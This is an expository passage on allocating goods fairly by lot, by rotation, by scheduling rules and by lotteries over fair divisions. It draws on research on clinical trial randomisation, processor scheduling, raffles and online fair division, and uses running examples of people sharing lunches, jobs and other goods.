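A cook who wants Ruth and Omar to end up with nearly equal shares can toss a coin on the first morning to decide who gets that day's lunch, and then let the two take turns. Before the toss, each has a half chance of getting any given day's lunch and can expect fifty of the hundred, the same as with a hundred separate tosses. But separate tosses leave them about eight lunches apart on average, while taking turns never leaves them more than one apart. Unlike the single toss in the earlier example, which decided all hundred lunches, this one decides only who goes first.

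Taking turns also limits the wait between wins. The two villages that tossed for a daily food delivery each ran a serious risk of losing seven times in a row. If they took turns, neither would go more than one day without food. Rigging also matters less, because Omar can see whose turn it is, and he would lose at most one lunch to a crooked first toss.

### Taking turns when the goods differ

*Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues, 2023) studies groups that repeatedly divide the same set of different items, such as housemates with a list of chores. If the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of people, the group can sort the items into bundles and rotate them so that everyone gets each bundle equally often and nobody has reason to envy anyone else. With any other number of rounds, this may be impossible. For example, if two people share one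 prized item over three rounds, one must get it twice and the other once.

Rotating bundles among people ignores their preferences. Suppose Ruth values one item at 4 and another at 5, while Omar values them at 3 and 9. If each takes both items in two rounds out of four, Ruth gets 18 points and Omar gets 24. If Ruth instead takes her 4-point item every time and the other item once, leaving it to Omar in the other three rounds, she gets 21 and he gets 27. Igarashi and colleagues prove that two people with an even number of rounds can always avoid both envy and allocations that could be improved for one person without hurting the other. Larger groups sometimes have to accept one or the other.

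*Best of Both Worlds* (Freeman, Shah and Vaish, 2020) shows that letting people choose their own items and rotating who chooses first does not always prevent lasting envy. In one case that fits the paper's example, a woman values three goods at 1.1, 1 and 0.6, and two other people have different tastes. After the three have gone through all six possible picking orders, she has goods worth 5.5 to her, but one of the others has goods that she values at 5.6. The same shortfall recurs in every cycle, so her envy per round does not shrink towards zero, as it would if lots were drawn for each good separately.

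### The price of a predictable turn

After the first toss, everyone knows who will get lunch on every later day. If the canteen serves steak and soup on alternate days, one person gets steak every time, even though nobody has cheated. A cook who liked Ruth could also arrange the menu to suit her turns, which he couldn't do if a new toss decided each lunch.

Medical researchers had this problem when they gave a new treatment to every other patient in a trial. Berger, Bour and colleagues (2021) explain in *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* that an investigator who knows the next assignment can choose which patient to enrol for it. According to *Does randomization matter in rare disease clinical trials*, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill therefore proposed random allocation instead of alternation for the 1948 trial of the antibiotic streptomycin.

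Most trials now use a compromise between coin tosses and alternation. A common one assigns patients in blocks of four, with two patients on each treatment in random order. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Risk of selection bias in randomised trials*, calculate that somebody keeping count can guess the next assignment 83% of the time when one treatment has one more patient than the other, and every time when it has two more. In a survey they cite, 16% of investigators admitted keeping count to predict assignments. *Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* mentions a collection of more than 30 trials in which people suspected somebody had got round the schedule.

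Another compromise is the "big stick" rule, under which a fair coin decides each turn until one side is ahead by a set limit, and the other side then gets the next turn. The table compares these rules for Ruth and Omar's lunches and assumes an observer who knows the rule and remembers every past result.

| Rule | Largest possible gap | How often the observer guesses the next winner |
|---|---|---|
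| A fresh coin every day | No limit | 50% |
| Big stick with a limit of two | 2 lunches | 63% |
| Shuffled blocks of four days | 2 lunches | 71% |
| A coin for the first of every two days | 1 lunch | 75% |
| A coin on the first day, then alternation | 1 lunch | 100% after the first day |

The big stick rule keeps the gap as small as blocks of four do, but its assignments are harder to predict because it forces one only when the gap reaches the limit. A decision maker worried that menus differ from day to day could toss a coin on the first of every two days and give the second day's lunch to the other person. This keeps the gap to at most one lunch and leaves it to chance who gets the steak.

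How much predictability matters depends on whether anybody can exploit it. A trial investigator who can guess the next treatment can distort the trial by choosing which patient to enrol next. In the canteen, predictability is mostly a convenience, since Omar knows when to bring sandwiches. The two nurses who both want Christmas Day off would probably rather know now which years they will get.

### Keeping earlier winners out

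Excluding earlier winners from later draws is the closest equivalent to taking turns when there are more than two people. Huesch and Brady (2010), in *Allowing repeat winners*, asked 261 people, mostly students at Duke University, about a pair of raffles with ten entrants and a $50 prize in each. The winner of the first raffle could enter the second in one version but not in the other, which left the remaining nine entrants with a one-in-nine chance each.

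Each entrant wins $10 on average whether or not the first winner can enter the second raffle. If the first winner is excluded, each entrant's chance of winning the second raffle is still one in ten (9/10 × 1/9). Excluding the first winner slightly reduces the spread of winnings. If winners can enter again, an entrant has an 81% chance of winning nothing, an 18% chance of $50 and a 1% chance of $100, for a variance of 450. If they can't, the chances are 80% for nothing and 20% for $50, for a variance of 400.

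When respondents imagined taking part themselves, 78% wanted the earlier winner kept out, and 75% did when they imagined ten other people taking part. Of the 255 who answered both questions, 169 chose exclusion both times. Since the two versions differ very little in money, this is some of the best evidence that people care about how wins are spread over a series as well as the chances in each draw.

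It isn't clear that fairness motivated them. Only 25 respondents gave fairness as a reason for exclusion when they imagined themselves in the raffles, though 71 did as onlookers. Many more wrote about having better odds. The question showed a one-in-nine chance beside a one-in-ten chance, and some people may have preferred the higher chance without noticing that the winner had lost the chance to win again. The prizes were also hypothetical, although Huesch and Brady mention an earlier pilot with real rewards that gave similar answers.

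The rule makes a much bigger difference over a long series than over two raffles. Suppose the canteen raffles a thousand lunches among a hundred people, excluding each winner until everybody has won and then starting a new round. After a thousand lunches, each person has had exactly ten, whereas drawing from all hundred people every time would typically leave somebody with three or fewer. The drawback is again that some draws are predictable, because the last person left in each round is certain to win.

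Huesch and Brady leave open what people would think of the reverse case, in which lots assign an unpleasant task and someone who has already done it asks to be excused. They also raise subsidised fertility treatment, where a couple may already have had a child through an earlier draw. Excluding that couple from later draws is easier to defend than excluding a lunch winner, since a first child probably matters more to a childless couple than a second does to parents.

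### Sharing a processor's time

A computer that runs several programs at once has to decide many times a second which of them uses the processor next. Each decision has very low stakes, and errors in the allocation are easy to measure. *Lottery Scheduling* (Waldspurger and Weihl, 1994) proposed deciding by lot. Each program holds a number of tickets, the computer draws one ticket for each short slice of time, and the program that holds it runs. A program with twice as many tickets as another can expect twice as much time.

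A year later, *Stride Scheduling* (Waldspurger and Weihl, 1995) replaced the draw with a form of taking turns. Each program gets a stride, a number inversely proportional to its tickets, and a counter that starts at the stride. The computer always runs the program with the lowest counter, then adds that program's stride to its counter. If programs A, B and C hold three, two and one tickets, their strides can be 2, 3 and 6. With ties going to the earlier letter, the programs run in the repeating order A, B, A, A, B, C, so each gets exactly its share of every six slices.

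Under the lottery, the expected error in a program's number of turns grows with the square root of the number of draws, just as the gap between Ruth and Omar does. With strides, the error between any two programs never exceeds one turn, however long the series. In a simulation of a million slices, two programs held tickets in the ratio 7 to 3, and the one with fewer tickets waited at most 39 slices under the lottery and 4 with strides. When the ratio was 19 to 1, its waits ranged up to 194 slices under the lottery but were almost always exactly 20 with strides.

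Fairness between every pair of programs doesn't guarantee fairness overall. Waldspurger and Weihl describe one program with 100 tickets and a hundred others with one ticket each. The large program should get half the time, but the simple stride rule gives it the first hundred slices, fifty more than its share by then. Dividing the time first between groups of programs and then within each group cut the largest error in their simulation to 4.5 slices. A decision maker who takes turns between a large school and many small ones could likewise give the large school too many of the early turns.

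### Lotteries over fair divisions

Taking turns requires several rounds, but a well-designed lottery can keep results close together even when a decision maker divides several goods only once. *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization* (Babaioff and Grofman, 2026) gives the example of dividing 11 identical goods between two people. A coin toss could decide who gets all 11, or it could decide who gets six and who gets five. Each person's expected share is 5.5 goods either way, but few people would choose the first toss.

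Researchers call this approach "best of both worlds". The decision maker first finds shares that are fair in expectation, then turns them into a lottery in which every possible result is roughly fair. Shares are envy-free if nobody values another person's goods above their own. An envy-free result is often impossible when goods can't be divided, so Freeman and colleagues use a looser standard for the results, envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). Under EF1, Omar may envy Ruth only if removing some single good from her bundle would end his envy.

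Suppose Ruth and Omar must divide a bicycle, a guitar, a camera and a lamp. Ruth values them at 10, 6, 4 and 1 points. Omar values the bicycle and lamp as she does, but the camera is worth 6 to him and the guitar 4. Freeman and colleagues' method works in stages:

1. Ruth and Omar imagine eating the goods like cake, at the same speed, each starting with their favourite, until each has eaten as much as one whole good. They share the bicycle, and then Ruth eats half the guitar while Omar eats half the camera.
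2. A coin turns these half shares into whole goods. Either Ruth gets the bicycle and Omar the camera, or Ruth gets the guitar and Omar the bicycle. Each result has a half chance, so each person's chance of each good matches the share they ate.
3. They repeat this with the two goods that are left. Both now want the same one more than the lamp, so a second coin decides who gets it.

There are four possible results, each with a chance of one in four.

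| | Ruth gets | Omar gets | Worth to Ruth | Worth to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bicycle, lamp | Guitar, camera | 11 | 10 |
| B | Bicycle, guitar | Camera, lamp | 16 | 7 |
| C | Guitar, camera | Bicycle, lamp | 10 | 11 |
| D | Guitar, lamp | Bicycle, camera | 7 | 16 |

Each person expects goods worth 11 points and values the other's expected share at 10, so neither envies the other before the draw. But at least one of them envies the other after every possible result. In result B, Omar has 7 points and values Ruth's goods at 14. Without the bicycle, he would value her goods at 4, less than his own 7, so the result passes EF1.

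Other standards in this literature are stricter or looser, and the four results show how they differ.

| Standard | What it requires | Results that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | Nobody values another's goods above their own | None |
| Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) | Removing some one good from the envied bundle ends the envy | A, B, C, D |
| Envy-freeness up to any good (EFX) | Removing any one good, even the least valuable, ends the envy | A, C |
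| Proportionality | Each of *n* people gets at least 1/*n* of the total, as they value it (here 10.5) | None |
| Proportionality up to one good (PROP1) | Each person would reach that share with one more good from somebody else | A, B, C, D |
| Maximin share | Each person gets at least what they could secure by making the bundles and taking the worst one (here 10) | A, C |
| Efficiency, even if goods could be split | No other division, including one that splits goods, helps somebody without hurting anybody | B, D |

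In this example, the results with the closest shares waste some value. Results A and C give one person both the guitar and the camera, although each person has a clear favourite between the two. A decision maker can therefore choose among several lotteries that are all fair in expectation.

| Lottery | Each person's expected value | What each may end up with |
|---|---|---|
| One toss for all four goods | 10.5 | 0 or 21 |
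| A toss between A and C | 10.5 | 10 or 11 |
| Freeman and colleagues' method | 11 | 7, 10, 11 or 16 |
| A toss between B and D | 11.5 | 7 or 16 |

The toss between B and D corresponds to eating all the goods without stopping to toss a coin halfway. The computer scientist Haris Aziz later proved that a lottery over EF1 results can always deliver the shares from this kind of eating too. People who dislike large gaps may prefer the toss between A and C, even though each of them gets one point less on average.

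#### What no lottery can combine

Freeman and colleagues also prove that no method can always provide proportional shares in expectation and results that are both EF1 and efficient, if efficiency is judged against allocations that split goods. Suppose Ruth values a book at 1 and a pair of headphones at 2, and Omar values them at 1 and 3. EF1 requires one good each. Giving Ruth the headphones is inefficient, because she would be just as happy with the book and half the headphones, and Omar would prefer the other half to the book. The only acceptable result therefore gives Omar the headphones and Ruth the book. Since a lottery has no other result to choose, Ruth always gets 1 point out of 3, less than the half that proportionality requires.

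If the same division came up every year, Omar would get the headphones every time because he wants them more, and Ruth would lose out more with each repetition. But the proof relies on splitting the headphones in half, which nobody can do in practice. If a decision maker requires only that no other division of whole goods does better, they can toss a coin for the headphones here. Freeman and colleagues could not determine whether this weaker kind of efficiency is always compatible with the other two standards.

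The conflict also depends on how varied people's values are. The example uses three values. According to *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair Allocation of Indivisible and Mixed Goods* (2024), if everyone assigns each good one of the same two values, a lottery can be envy-free in expectation and produce only results that are efficient and meet the stricter EFX standard.

#### Why a smaller variance is not enough

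One simple rule is to pick, among the lotteries that are proportional in expectation, the one with the smallest total variance in what people get. Babaioff and Grofman prove that this works when everyone values the goods alike, because every possible result is then envy-free up to any good (EFX). If people's values differ, the rule can fail even with two people and two goods.

Suppose Ruth values a bicycle at 90 and a lamp at 10, and Omar values them at 60 and 40. Giving Ruth the bicycle and Omar the lamp leaves Omar with 40, less than his half share of 50. If each must get one good, the only lottery that is proportional for both is a fair toss for the bicycle, which has a total variance of 1,700. Another lottery gives Ruth the bicycle and Omar the lamp with probability 5/6, and gives Omar both goods with probability 1/6. Ruth can then expect 75 and Omar 50, and the total variance is 1,625.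 Because its variance is lower, the shortcut ranks this lottery above the fair toss, even though it sometimes leaves Ruth with nothing, an outcome the shortcut was supposed to prevent.

### Goods that arrive one at a time

These methods assume that the decision maker can see all the goods at the start. Earlier, Ruth and Omar tossed for 99 lunches and a weekend away worth 100 lunches. A cook who knew about the weekend in advance could toss for it and give all 99 lunches to the loser, leaving them with 100 and 99. If the weekend comes up only after they have taken turns at the lunches, one of them finishes with about 150 and the other with about 50. That result still passes PROP1, because the loser would have more than an equal share with the weekend added, and PROP1 sets no limit on the size of the added good.

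Computer scientists test these rules against an imagined opponent who chooses the values of the goods to make the result as unfair as possible. Neoh and Teh (2026), in *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division*, prove that if the opponent sees who got each good before choosing the next, no rule can guarantee everyone any fixed fraction of an equal share, however small, even after each person adds a fixed number of other people's goods to their own. In the proof, the opponent reduces two people's margins in turn until both are small, then offers one last good that both want. Drawing lots doesn't help, because the opponent reacts to each draw.

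Drawing lots can help if the opponent has to fix all the goods in advance, as a food bank's donors in effect do. But it can't improve a guarantee that must hold for every possible outcome, as Chen and Long show in a short proof. Wherever a random rule could choose any of several people, a rule without chance can choose whichever of them comes first on a list. The random rule could have produced the same outcome, so if all of its outcomes are fair, this one is too. The rule without chance therefore gives the same guarantee, and an opponent can work out its choices in advance.

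Chen and Long's quota rule offers a guarantee that may occasionally fail. Goods of similar value pass down a fixed list of people, and each person takes exactly one of every few goods that reach them. Everyone has the same expected share. In large groups, the worst-off person's goods, plus the best good that somebody else got, are worth on average at least about 38% of an equal share. Independent draws do not guarantee any fixed fraction by this measure.

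Cohen, Teh and Wooldridge (2026), in *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary*, instead use a rule that tracks who has fallen behind and favours them. Its guarantee weakens much more slowly than that of independent draws as the group grows or as the decision maker demands more certainty. However, expected shares are no longer exactly equal, so compensating for bad luck can reduce ex ante fairness. It need not do so when the goods are identical, as with the alternating lunches.

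Cohen and colleagues show that everyone can get almost all of an equal share, with high probability, if no single good is too valuable compared with that share. Independent draws give the same guarantee only if the goods are much smaller. Advance information also helps. If the decision maker knows only how much each person values the best good that will ever arrive, Neoh and Teh give a rule that uses no randomness and always secures each person 19/30 of an equal share, counting one extra good.

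A decision maker who divides many goods among many people as the goods arrive can reasonably promise each person a decent share, but not an absence of envy. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every random rule, there is a series of goods on which the chance of meeting even a weakened form of EF1 shrinks exponentially with the number of people.

### Goods that are themselves lotteries

Sometimes chance enters after the division, as with Tina and Sam's unexplored fishing ground, where the split that looked fair beforehand almost always left Sam envious. Igarashi and Oh find that, for two people, a division that is fair in expectation also has the best possible chance of leaving nobody envious if two conditions hold. Each good has the same possible values, with the same probabilities, for both people, and the value of every good is a sum of independent draws from one common source.

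The best possible chance may still be low. Suppose Tina and Sam each take one of two identical grounds, and let *t* be the chance that both grounds yield the same amount of a given fish. Tina avoids envy if her ground holds at least as much tuna as Sam's, which has probability (1 + *t*)/2. The same is true of Sam and salmon, so the chance that neither envies the other is

((1 + *t*)/2)².

If exact ties are rare, the chance of no envy is close to 25%. A perfectly even division leaves somebody envious about three times in four, but the gap is often only a few fish. The chance of no envy therefore seems too harsh a standard for a daily catch, and the size of the gap is more informative.

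With three or more people, the two kinds of fairness can conflict even when every good has the same odds for everyone. Igarashi and Oh prove that this conflict disappears for many familiar distributions, including the bell curve.

### One good and one decision

None of these rules brings Ruth's and Omar's results closer together when the employer fills one job once. The standards for judging results also stop being useful. Giving Ruth the job without a coin toss passes EF1 and EFX, because Omar's envy would disappear if the job did. It passes PROP1, because he would have his share if he had the job. It also gives him his maximin share, which is nothing, because one of the two bundles must be empty. Babaioff and Grofman use a single good to make the same point, and Freeman and colleagues note that every allocation passes EF1 when each person gets exactly one item. Tossing a coin is still better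 than giving Ruth the job outright, but only before the result is known. To bring the results closer together, the employer has to change what it divides.

The simplest way to bring actual shares closer to expected shares is to split what is being allocated. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study where to put a facility that several people must travel to. If two people live two kilometres apart and a coin toss puts a clinic beside one of their homes, each has an expected trip of one kilometre, but one will travel nothing and the other two kilometres. If the clinic is halfway between them, each will travel one kilometre. In Elster's example of the two equally likely fathers, Sweden likewise divided the cost of the child between them. Splitting works less well when the parts together are worth less than the whole. Ruth and Omar could share the job, but half a salary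 may not be enough for either of them to live on.

Sharing over time works for a parking space, a holiday home or the chair of a committee. It turns one decision into a short series, so a coin toss only has to settle who goes first. Bundling is similar but needs no second round, because the loser gets something else of value at once. If two nurses each value Christmas Day off at 10 points and New Year's Day off at 6, and the loser of the toss for Christmas automatically gets New Year's Day, the gap between them falls from 10 points to 4. The ward can do this because it controls both days, but an employer with one vacancy may have nothing comparable to offer.

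Compensation can close the gap when money is an acceptable substitute. Suppose Ruth and Omar inherit a piano that is worth $1,000 to her and $600 to him. If Ruth takes it and pays Omar anything from $300 to $500, neither would prefer the other's share, so they don't need to flip a coin. If it is worth $1,000 to both, the payment has to be exactly $500, and it doesn't matter who gets the piano. Broome's idea that a claim is to a particular good limits this remedy. A payment may make up for not getting a piano, but it wouldn't meet a patient's need for a kidney.

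A decision maker can also favor the loser in the next allocation. The employer might toss a coin for this job and, if Omar loses, guarantee him the next vacancy. A hospital might give patients who have lost one draw a better chance in the next. Omar gains only if a second vacancy comes up while he still wants it, and a patient gains only if they are still alive when the next kidney arrives.
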